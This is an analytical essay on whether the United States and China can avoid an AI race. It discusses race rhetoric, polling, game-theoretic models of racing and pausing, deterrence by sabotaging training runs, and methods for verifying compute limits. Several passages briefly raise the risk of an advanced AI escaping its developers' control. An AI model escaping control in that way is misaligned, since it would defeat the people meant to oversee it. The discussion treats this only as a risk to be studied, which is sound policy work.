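A country that believes it is leading a race has reason to suspect a rival's safety proposals, because the rival gains if the leader slows down, whatever the rival's motives. Doug Kelly, who heads the Meta-funded group, said Chinese propaganda was "running a co-ordinated push" against American data centres and that politicians such as Sanders were "walking right into it". PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press story, says in its headline that each country sees the other as the problem.

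Kelly is a lobbyist, however, and there is little evidence that officials have turned down a particular Chinese offer because they thought it was a trick. Bessent's record even suggests that an official can distrust a rival's motives and still negotiate. After the Sanders event, he wrote that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any other nation set the global standard. Within about a week, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the two governments were weighing official talks on AI, which Bessent would lead.

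Suspicion should hurt proposals most when neither side can check them. If China offered a cap on training compute with inspections, American officials could test the offer by asking for details. They could not test a general appeal to slow down, and could easily dismiss it as an attempt to catch up.

### Growing secrecy

AI Frontiers explains that the military idea of victory encourages secrecy because a government preparing for a war fought with AI would want to limit what its opponent knows about its systems, and to keep those systems from third countries that might leak them. Rendall and colleagues argue that racing makes public debate about the risks harder for the same reason. Trump applied this logic to cooperation with China when he said that a leader does not "open it up".

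So far, commercial motives have worked against secrecy. Sacks's version of victory requires American companies to export as much technology as they can, and almost all Chinese developers publish their models' weights. Greater secrecy would most harm joint testing and verified limits, which depend on disclosure, but would hardly affect a promise about nuclear weapons.

### Racing in reply

The last danger is that American talk of a race persuades China to start one. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, from Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows the Chinese economy, describes a "snowball effect" in which tighter American controls lead "a cornered China" to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly around Taiwan. The magazine Phenomenal World (2025) judges that Biden's chip restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. In August 2025, after Beijing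 summoned Nvidia to explain an alleged capability that the company denied its chips had, UTS (2025) expected China to push harder for self-sufficiency "from software to silicon".

These are responses to export controls, though, and China might have responded the same way if American leaders had never mentioned a race. Still, Transformer reports that Biden imposed the controls partly because of the belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. That belief therefore contributed to a policy that gave China a stronger reason to build its own chips, but this does not amount to a Chinese race to superintelligence. China also announced its ambition to lead in 2017, before most of the American talk of a race, which suggests that the race did not have a purely American origin.

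Evidence about the effect of words alone is very thin. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released the Action Plan. A Chinese participant at one meeting there said that the plan's first line, about global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but it describes a plausible way for race framing to do harm. Chinese advocates of restraint have domestic opponents too, and those opponents can use an American promise to dominate to argue against restraint.

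Supporters of an American lead, by contrast, think it would make later restraint easier. Aschenbrenner argued that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader could give up part of its advantage to make AI safe and then negotiate from strength. On that view, talk of winning helps because it sustains the effort needed to build the lead. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes Washington would use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration wants to.

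### What the public thinks

Most Americans also want their country to lead in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a nationally representative survey of 2,000 people in spring 2025. Asked to rate the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 to 10, 37 percent chose 10 and 72 percent chose at least 6. Concern about a Chinese lead was almost identical, with 38 percent choosing the highest level and 72 percent at least 6. People who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about a Chinese lead. RAND infers that this worry comes from broader attitudes to China.

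Unlike RAND, the polling company Change Research asked people what they would give up for the lead. Swartz reports the results in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. In a survey of 2,702 registered voters on 3–7 April 2026, a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if this might mean ceding the lead to China. Republicans were less keen than Democrats or independents, but more of them favoured regulation than opposed it. A survey of 2,299 voters in March 2025 had found majorities both for stricter rules at the expense of competitiveness and for keeping the American lead and slowing China's AI development.

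An older experiment tested whether arguments about the race change people's minds. In GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report on American attitudes to AI, researchers first told every respondent that leading analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. They then randomly assigned some respondents to read a short news article, of which there were three versions:

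- a National Security Council official urging heavy investment to stay ahead of China;
- a warning that the arms race could raise the risk of catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk;
- the same warning, with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

All respondents then rated two statements. One favoured more military AI, even at the risk of worsening the arms race. The other favoured working hard to cooperate with China, even if the United States had to give up some of its advantages. On average, respondents weakly agreed with both, and their two answers were almost uncorrelated (−0.05).

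Most of the messages had little effect, and the appeal to stay ahead of China had no clear effect on support for either policy. The exception was the Musk article, which reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent. The Hawking article gave the same warning about war but did not have the same effect, so the Musk result may be partly due to the messenger or to chance.

The experiment cannot measure the effect of race framing as a whole, because the people who read no article had also just heard that an arms race was beginning. A better test would compare these people with others who read a neutral description of AI in both countries. The findings also predate ChatGPT, and one short article is a weak substitute for years of speeches and advertising.

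The same researchers found that public beliefs about the contest can be inaccurate. Of the respondents asked about China, 52 percent rated its AI research above average or best in the world, while 46 percent of those asked about the United States said the same of American research. The researchers considered both countries world leaders by almost any absolute measure.

Opinion data cannot show what leaders believe, what their intelligence agencies tell them or what they would sign. Leaders also answer to donors, party colleagues and military advisers, whose views may differ from those of voters. Except for GovAI's question about cooperation, these surveys asked about American leadership or American rules. None asked about a verified limit that would also bind China, and none measured opinion in China. Even a clear majority may not change a president's position. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of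 17–20 September 2026, 55 percent of Americans said it would be good to slow AI development, but on 26 September Trump said the country "is not going to be putting on brakes".

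## Does a decisive prize rule out agreement?

Some opponents of a slowdown think no president could safely agree to one, whatever voters wanted. The commentator Hunter Ash wrote in 2026, "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button," which the forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes and disputes. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, made a narrower case in October 2025, after the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely. The think tank warned that a pause by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) try to answer that warning in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*

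The full argument runs as follows:

1. The winner of the race takes nearly everything.
2. A state that pauses while its rival races loses.
3. Neither state can catch the other cheating in time to respond.
4. So each state does better by racing, whatever the other does.

If the conclusion is right, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, but each gains by racing whether or not its rival does. A treaty would fail because each side would break it and expect the other to do the same.

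The argument applies only to agreements that affect who wins, such as a cap on training compute, and not to a promise about nuclear launches.

### Testing the premises

The winner would take nearly everything only if the conditions for a decisive advantage were met, and all of them are in doubt. Katzke and Futerman grant that the prize would be decisive but argue that this makes racing more dangerous, because an AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its own developer if it escaped control. Even if it stayed under control, it could give the few people who ran it the means to overthrow American democracy.

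A government that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would also have a reason to attack its rival's data centres first. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. China might not grasp what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing. The United States might keep its project secret, but the project is probably too large to hide. Or China might believe it could still win, but then the race would be close and the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

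Racing can still be rational for a state that expects its rival to race. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which Washington sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if Washington holds back. Washington considers a Chinese superintelligence just as bad as losing control of its own, whether or not China keeps control. A government that cared only about survival would build it. By the same arithmetic, an agreement would change that decision only if it brought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 percent.

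The claim that a pausing state loses is too strong. Under the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses against an equally capable racer still wins 18 percent of the time when there is little uncertainty about the technology, and 32 percent when there is a moderate amount. A state well ahead could pause for a while with better odds. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), also raises the possibility that minor accidents could cause a public backlash and stall the country that hurried.

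Detecting cheating is partly a technical problem. Even an imperfect chance of detection makes cheating less attractive, as long as the other state can respond before the cheater has won. The premise leaves out this effect because it assumes that detection is all or nothing.

The larger problem is that the conclusion would not follow even if all three premises were true. They give a state good reason to race if its rival is racing, but they do not show that it should race if its rival pauses, because a lone racer also creates a risk of catastrophe that would be absent if both paused. The argument also needs the premise that winning is worth that risk.

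### A worked game

A simple game shows how serious the risk would have to be. It is an illustration adapted from the model of Roussel and colleagues, and its numbers are not forecasts. Two equally capable states each decide whether to race or to pause, where pausing means continuing slowly with full precautions. The game can end in three ways:

- A safe win is worth 1.
- A safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1 the loser gets nothing, and if W is 0.4 the loser still gets 0.6.
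- A catastrophe is worth −C to both states.

Racing brings catastrophe with probability r, and pausing carries no such risk. If only one state races, it wins unless there is a catastrophe. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning.

Two pausing states can each expect 1 − W/2. A state that races alone can expect (1 − r) − rC. Pausing is therefore the best reply to a pause when

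1 − W/2 ≥ (1 − r) − rC, which simplifies to C ≥ W/(2r) − 1.

Roussel and colleagues set r at 15 percent, based mainly on a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of extremely bad outcomes. Those answers concern advanced AI in general, so they are only a rough guide to the danger of racing. With r at 0.15 and W at 1, a state should match the other's pause if C is at least 2.33. With W at 0.4, the threshold falls to 0.33. A decisive prize therefore makes agreement harder but does not rule it out.

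The table gives one state's expected payoff when the winner takes everything (W = 1).

| Choices | Catastrophe costs 1 | Catastrophe costs 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both states pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| This state races alone | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Both states race | 0.275 | −0.175 |
| This state pauses alone | −0.15 | −0.60 |

When catastrophe means a loss of 1, each state does better by racing alone than by joining a mutual pause, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Raising the loss to 4 turns it into a trust game, in which each state prefers a mutual pause to racing alone but fears being the only one to pause.

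Racing remains the best reply to racing in both columns. Once the rival races, both states face the 15 percent risk, and a state that pauses gives up its chance of winning without reducing that risk. Joining the race raises its expected payoff by (1 − r)W/2, or 0.425 here, however terrible the catastrophe would be. Fear of catastrophe can therefore keep two states from starting a race, but in this game it cannot make one of them stop once the other is racing.

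A state in the trust game has to judge how likely its rival is to pause. If catastrophe means a loss of 4 and the winner takes everything, the state should pause only if it is at least 63 percent confident that its rival will. If W is 0.4, 24 percent confidence is enough. Race framing could do harm in this way even where both governments fear catastrophe, because the more decisive they believe the prize to be, the more they must trust each other to pause.

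Detection helps by making a secret race less advantageous. Suppose the rival notices half the time and then joins early enough to make the race equal. With W at 1, the loss from catastrophe needed to make pausing the better choice falls from 2.33 to 0.92.

These results depend on how safe a pause would be. If careful development carried a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and racing carried 15 percent, a pause would remove only a third of the danger, and C would have to be at least 8 instead of 2.33. A sceptic who thinks slower development would improve safety only slightly therefore has good reason to reject a slowdown, even if catastrophe would be very bad.

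The value of losing matters just as much. The game assumes that a safe loss is never worse than 0, but some officials might regard Chinese domination as equal to catastrophe. They should then match a pause only if racing had at least a 50 percent chance of ending in disaster. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind, reasoning like people who said "Better dead than Red" during the Cold War.

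### Why the published models disagree

The RAND study has "prisoner's dilemma" in its title, but its model also allows for a trust game. Each country either develops AI at a baseline pace or accelerates. The first to reach AGI receives A, the other receives B, and both lose c if either accelerated. If only one country accelerates, the other comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. Accelerating alone therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B).

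If that gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, mutual restraint is stable too. Suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and the careful country has a 10 percent chance of being first. The gain is then 3.2, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if c is 3 but not if c is 4.

Katzke and Futerman consider the dangers of the race extreme, so they conclude that it is a trust game. In their example, each state gets 10 from mutual restraint and 1 from a mutual race, while a lone racer gets 2 and a state that holds back alone gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it is more than 11 percent confident that its rival will, so they think verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough. But they chose the payoffs to illustrate their view, so the example cannot prove it. The two papers agree on the logic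 but disagree about how the danger compares with the prize.

A pause also means different things in different models. In the game of Roussel and colleagues, both states keep working towards superintelligence and one eventually wins, so a state that dreads defeat has reason to fear even a pause that both sides observe. In the game in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a mutual pause means that nobody builds superintelligence. Whether to break such a pause depends only on how bad catastrophe is compared with how good winning is. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 percent risk of catastrophe is enough to make the pause stable.

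That result does not depend on how bad losing would be. Someone terrified of Chinese domination might therefore find a complete halt easier to accept than a slower race, if they trusted China to observe the halt. This condition is demanding, because the more they fear defeat, the worse it would still be for them to be deceived.

Roussel and colleagues get a wider range of outcomes by letting one state be ahead and by allowing the slower one to win sometimes. They call the possible outcomes "worlds":

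- In Preemption, both states race.
- In Trust, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable.
- In Safe Harmony, both states pause without needing assurance from each other.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races.

Suppose the states are equal, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology. By the paper's formulas, the states are in Preemption if the harm from catastrophe is below about 1.6, in Trust if it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and in Safe Harmony if it is higher. With moderate uncertainty, the boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 2.2 because haste is less likely to decide the result. Safe Harmony is possible because a state that pauses against a racer may still win, and a careful winner averts the catastrophe. In the worked game, a pausing state cannot win against a racer.

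The oldest of these models, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), lets each team choose any level of precautions from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. The more precautions the winner took, the lower the chance of disaster. "Enmity" ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

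Suppose two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, and full precautions would set a team back by as much as the largest possible gap in capability between them. At an enmity of 1, each team takes half the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. At an enmity of 0.5, both take full precautions and the chance is zero. Talk of a decisive contest raises enmity in this sense if it makes officials see Chinese success as a disaster.

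In this model, knowing about capabilities makes disaster more likely. At an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, whether each team learns only its own capability or everyone's is public. This could be a problem for agreements, such as joint testing, that show the two countries how close they are. But the teams in the model cannot make agreements, and the information they receive is about who is ahead, not whether a rival is keeping a promise. In the RAND model, knowing whether a rival is keeping a promise makes cooperation easier to sustain.

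Abraham and colleagues also study countries that choose again every round until one of them reaches AGI. Cooperation can last if AGI is unlikely in any given round and both countries do better in the meantime by showing restraint than by racing, since each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other cheats. The threat becomes less effective as AGI comes to seem imminent, because a country that cheats might win before it can be punished. Repeated play also does not automatically build trust. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, starts from a game in which each country's best policy is to sabotage the other, and finds that repetition intensifies competition.

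None of the four models whose formulas or payoffs appear here lets the two governments estimate the danger differently, although in practice they may. If Washington thought catastrophe unlikely and Beijing feared it greatly, Washington would race and Beijing's best reply would usually be to race as well. A limit that one government would have kept can therefore fail because the other sees the situation as a prisoner's dilemma.

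Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are taking the danger more seriously. They point to President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the safety institutes that followed. Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Most of the official actions the paper cites date from 2023 and 2024, and Trump's refusal in September 2026 to slow AI development suggests that official concern can also recede.

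### Negotiating from strength

Aschenbrenner, who argues for a healthy US lead, accepts that the prize is decisive. In Situational Awareness, he proposed that the United States "cash in" part of its lead (quoted in Rendall et al.) by doing extra work on alignment, which means making AI pursue the aims its developers intend. The United States would then negotiate an international safety regime.

The first part of the plan does not require Beijing's cooperation. A country with a one-year lead could spend nine months on safety and still finish first, whereas a country with a two-month lead could not. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports this reasoning. When everyone's capability is public and enmity is at its maximum, the leader uses its whole lead for safety. It takes full precautions if its lead is large enough to allow them, and half of them if its lead is half that size.

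A lead does less to win the follower's consent. Suppose equal states would accept a mutual pause once the loss from catastrophe reached 1.6. If the leader had a 90 percent chance of winning when both states made the same choice, the follower would pause only if the loss reached about 3.7, because it would probably lose the race by playing safe. The leader would pause at a much lower loss, so much of the range between the two thresholds is Subversion. Each gamble by the follower would risk catastrophe, even if, as supporters of a lead can argue, most of those gambles would fail.

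The country that is behind might also turn to force, since a lead long enough to leave time for safety work is also long enough to alarm it. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner seems to assume the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and could then intimidate China into accepting a safety regime or overthrow its government with acceptable losses.

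Timing is also a problem, because the United States is not strong enough to dictate terms before it has superintelligence, and China would have no way to hold it to a promise of restraint afterwards.

An American offer would be more credible if it gave China something of value immediately. In the RAND model, a larger payoff for coming second reduces the temptation to accelerate. In the example above, raising that payoff from 2 to 6 would halve the gain from accelerating alone, from 3.2 to 1.6. A leader is well placed to make such an offer because it has the most to share, such as access to medical or industrial uses of its AI. But officials who describe the contest as winner-takes-all will find it hard to defend giving the loser a share.

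The plan also requires a longer lead than the few months the United States probably has. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of the 2024 forecasts, observes that Washington's commercial deals do not fit the security response Aschenbrenner expected.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues start from the same fear of a decisive prize but reach a different conclusion. If one state bids for dominance, its rivals are in danger whether it keeps control of its AI or loses it, so they have good reason to stop the project by secretly degrading its training runs or, as a last resort, attacking its data centres. A state that expects this response should not make the bid. Hendrycks and colleagues call this form of deterrence "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and argue that the major AI powers are already close to it.

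If its rival races, a government could sabotage the rival instead of racing too. The worked game shows how damaging the sabotage would have to be to deter racing. When catastrophe counts as a loss of 1 and the winner takes everything, a lone racer expects 0.70 and a state that joins in a mutual pause expects 0.50. If sabotage put the two states back on an equal footing, the racer would have lost nothing by racing. If it set the racer back so far that the rival won, a 29 percent chance of sabotage would be enough to make pausing the better choice.

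Two governments that could wreck each other's projects would have reasons to bargain, since neither could count on winning and both would want to avoid an attack that began with a misunderstanding. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend clearly communicated steps of escalation, data centres far from cities and openness about what happens inside them. Some of these measures would need Chinese cooperation, and they would count as arms control in Schelling and Halperin's sense even without a cap on anyone's AI.

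The threat may not be credible, however. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would work, and find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they think a government might risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it could see an intelligence explosion under way. By then it might have little time to act.

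Hendrycks and colleagues themselves mention a discouraging precedent. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but never attacked, although China could not yet have retaliated with nuclear weapons. A strike on a nuclear-armed China, or on the United States, would be far more dangerous for the attacker.

Deterrence also requires each side to know what would trigger an attack. A missile launch is a clear event, but AI development has no obvious point at which ordinary research becomes a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues list setting such thresholds among several "wicked problems", open-ended problems with no purely technical solution. A threshold set too low would invite constant attacks, and one set too high might allow a rival to win before anyone responded.

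The plan also conflicts with Aschenbrenner's, because a secure American lead requires keeping China out of American laboratories, while mutual deterrence requires that each side be able to penetrate the other's. Better security would make theft harder, but it might also leave China with no way to stop an American project short of bombing it.

Root's results suggest that sabotage could become routine instead of remaining a threat. In the basic version of the game, the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. The prospect of AI-derived "wonder weapons" and the option of a pre-emptive strike make the situation even less stable. The outlook improves only when Root adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and misaligned AI. These dangers could create conditions for cooperation on non-proliferation,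 an aim rivals can share while still competing.

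## Limits that can be verified, and what verification gives away

A mutual pause is worth little to a state that cannot tell whether its rival is complying. In the worked game, a pause required less than half as much fear of catastrophe when there was even a 50 percent chance of detecting a secret race in time to catch up. The prospects for a limit on AI therefore depend partly on what the two governments can find out about each other and what they would have to reveal.

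### What makes a limit verifiable

To make a limit verifiable, negotiators have to decide what monitors must observe, how sure they must be, and how soon they must detect a violation to leave time for a response. A bare promise not to build superintelligence doesn't establish what to observe, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) describes an agreement that would be easier to check. The United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a set amount of computation and allow monitoring of it. An undeclared run above that threshold would break the agreement, but a declared run could be any size. Each side would have warning of what the other was doing, but the agreement would be weaker than a cap on capability. National laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators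 of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly run technical secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and request access if something looked wrong.

Monitors of such an agreement would have to observe computation. The threshold might be 10²⁶ operations, a figure that some regulators already use.

Deciding how reliable verification must be is as much a political choice as a technical one. In early 1963 Moscow offered three inspections a year to police a nuclear test ban and Washington wanted seven, and neither number came from seismology. Daley cites Nancy Gallagher's history of these disputes, in which opponents of a ban stressed that a cheat might muffle an explosion in a large cavern, while supporters stressed how hard that would be. An AI agreement would start similar arguments about what size of undeclared training run monitors must be able to detect.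 Opponents of any agreement could present every imaginable evasion as proof that verification was impossible.

Speed matters because a monitor who discovers a training run after the developer has trained and copied the model is too late to give warning. The time available for detection may also shrink as AI development accelerates.

### How to check a declared run

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into four tasks. Monitors must confirm that:

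- each declared model came from the code and data that its developer reported;
- the model, code and data meet the agreed rules;
- the known data centres did no other large-scale work;
- no hidden data centre exists.

A determined cheat would choose whichever task the monitors did worst, so strength in the other three would not make up for it.

Verification would begin with counting chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to confirm that none are removed. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML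 of the Netherlands builds the most advanced lithography machines.

Monitors who know where the chips are also need to know what the chips are used for. A data centre could show this through compute accounting, which means keeping a ledger of every job it runs. Monitors would re-run a sample of the jobs to check that the ledger is accurate, then add up the chip-hours it accounts for. If too few unexplained hours remained for a forbidden run, the data centre would have shown its compliance.

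A larger data centre needs a more complete ledger. A hundred thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, working at an optimistic but realistic speed, could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. If the ledger accounted for 95 percent of their time, the remaining 5 percent would allow a secret run of that size in about eight months.

Devices could make the ledger harder to fake. Security features in a chip can log the code it runs, network taps can intercept the data passing between chips, and power meters can show whether a cluster is working harder than its ledger implies. Power readings alone can miss undeclared work, according to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), though re-running the declared jobs reduces the ambiguity.

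A cruder method restricts the connections between chips. Chips training a model together must exchange enormous amounts of data, whereas answering users' questions requires very little. Inspectors could limit the data flowing in and out of each group of, say, 128 chips, so the group could run a finished model but could not contribute efficiently to a large training run. Scher and Thiergart consider this especially promising because it needs only minor changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code.

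People are another source of evidence. A large secret run needs engineers, technicians and managers, any of whom might inform on it, contradict a colleague in an interview or draw the attention of foreign intelligence.

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and inspecting sites | Usable now | Requires physical access to data centres |
| Re-running declared jobs | Needs a computing centre that both sides trust | A cheat might design code or data to pass the check |
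| Records made by the chips | Some features are common, but a capable state could probably defeat them | Owners may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps and power meters | Need development, but engineers could add them to existing data centres | Both sides must trust the devices |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Nearly ready | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| National intelligence | In use now | Other countries cannot easily check its findings |

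The 2025 studies differ more in tone than in substance, since both expect the best tools to need more development. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the chip-based and sensor-based methods until researchers make substantial progress. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, believe that a serious effort could make rules for data centres verifiable within a few years. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still found the hardware methods "unevenly mature in practice".

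Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often replace the missing technology. An agreement signed soon would therefore have to rely on the most intrusive methods, with inspectors walking through data centres, while one signed several years from now might be able to use less intrusive ones.

### Hidden data centres

Finding undeclared sites is the hardest of the four tasks. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably spot data centres drawing more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, by their unusually large cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 chips uses the same sort of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container. The only open study behind the 10-megawatt figure tested an automated classifier, which found every larger site in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

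A state that disguised its data centre could hide a larger one. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult. At the speed used above, a hidden site with 10,000 chips, the limit of what satellites reliably find, could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations and break Daley's agreement in about four months. Informers and spies would have that long to expose it.

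Records of chip sales help limit how large a secret cluster could be. Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. That is a rough and very high upper limit on the cluster's size. They also note that intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites than public researchers can.

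### The thresholds in a draft treaty

The most detailed proposal for a strict limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition of states and each hold a veto.

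| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Advance report, monitoring, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Prohibited |
| Keeping more computing power together than 16 H100s provide | Only in monitored facilities, which states must declare within 120 days |

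The limit on clusters helps enforce the limit on training, because a prohibited run would be impractically slow on a cluster below the limit. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴.

These thresholds are very low by current standards. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the treaty would forbid developers from repeating work they have already done. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model. Other proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison would prohibit training only above 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ operations.

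A stricter limit is also harder to verify. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need four months to reach 10²⁶ operations but little more than a day to reach 10²⁴. To enforce the lower threshold, monitors would have to find clusters too small for satellites to recognise, so they would need to search many more buildings and question many more people. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its lead under the treaty. They accept both drawbacks because they consider a race to superintelligence far more dangerous.

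### The transparency–security trade-off

States have often refused to accept the security risks of verification. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that rivals seldom agree to limit weapons, even when an agreement would save both of them money, because the access inspectors need would also help an enemy. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain why agreements are rare, since a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere.

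In their model, one state can arm secretly and another monitors it. An agreement creates value by sparing both the cost of arming and conflict, and the monitoring state can use that value to reward compliance. Leaving aside the discount on future payoffs, the first state has reason to comply if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and S is the value the agreement creates. G is what the cheater would gain from success compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 10 percent, S is 5 and k is 1. A one-in-three chance of detection is then enough to deter cheating if G is 30, but the chance has to be 78 percent if G is 50.

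That sets the minimum amount of monitoring. The maximum depends on how much the monitoring reveals, because a state that learns enough about the other would gain more by attacking or arming itself than by keeping the agreement. If the minimum is above the maximum, no agreement is possible. States can avoid this problem if their own spies and satellites already provide the minimum, because no state then has to admit inspectors.

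Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods that account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. In the first, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing international inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, and the office that concealed the programmes also protected his life. Inspecting either would have helped the Americans who were trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had already penetrated inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he had something to hide, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

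Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not armies or air forces, which only inspectors could have checked. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have exposed how low its military stocks had fallen, and shown France how little Britain's promise to defend it was worth.

During the Cold War, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then concluded that it could not accept such inspections at its own sensitive sites. The 1987 treaty relied on narrower checks. American officials had devised a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a missile factory without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

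The evidence is strongest where records show leaders worrying about exposure, as British cabinet papers and captured recordings of Saddam's meetings do. The 1987 treaty is a less clear test because political judgment changed as well as technology. Soviet leaders dropped their objections to inspections largely because they decided that their generals were hiding waste and incompetence rather than real secrets. This shows that governments can misjudge how much an inspection would harm them.

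### Where frontier compute falls

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later identified two features of a technology that affect this trade-off. The first is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, which determines how closely monitors must look. The second is how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy, which determines what else monitors will see.

Missiles in fixed silos are easy to recognise and have few other uses, so they suit arms control. Nuclear plants are harder to judge, since the same equipment can make reactor fuel or bomb material, but they are separate from most other industry, and many states have accepted intrusive inspections of them. Biotechnology is difficult in both respects, because a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the surrounding factory may be full of unrelated trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe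 expect military AI to fall, like biotechnology, in what they call a "dead zone" for arms control.

Limits on frontier compute are easier to verify than limits on AI as a whole. Daley points out that a cluster of thousands of advanced chips is a large industrial installation that needs power, cooling and a narrow supply chain. Daley's agreement would also make monitoring easier, because monitors would only have to determine how much computation a training run used, not whether it was military or civilian. They would still have to distinguish training a new model from running an existing one, which is difficult from outside the building but easier than determining a developer's intentions.

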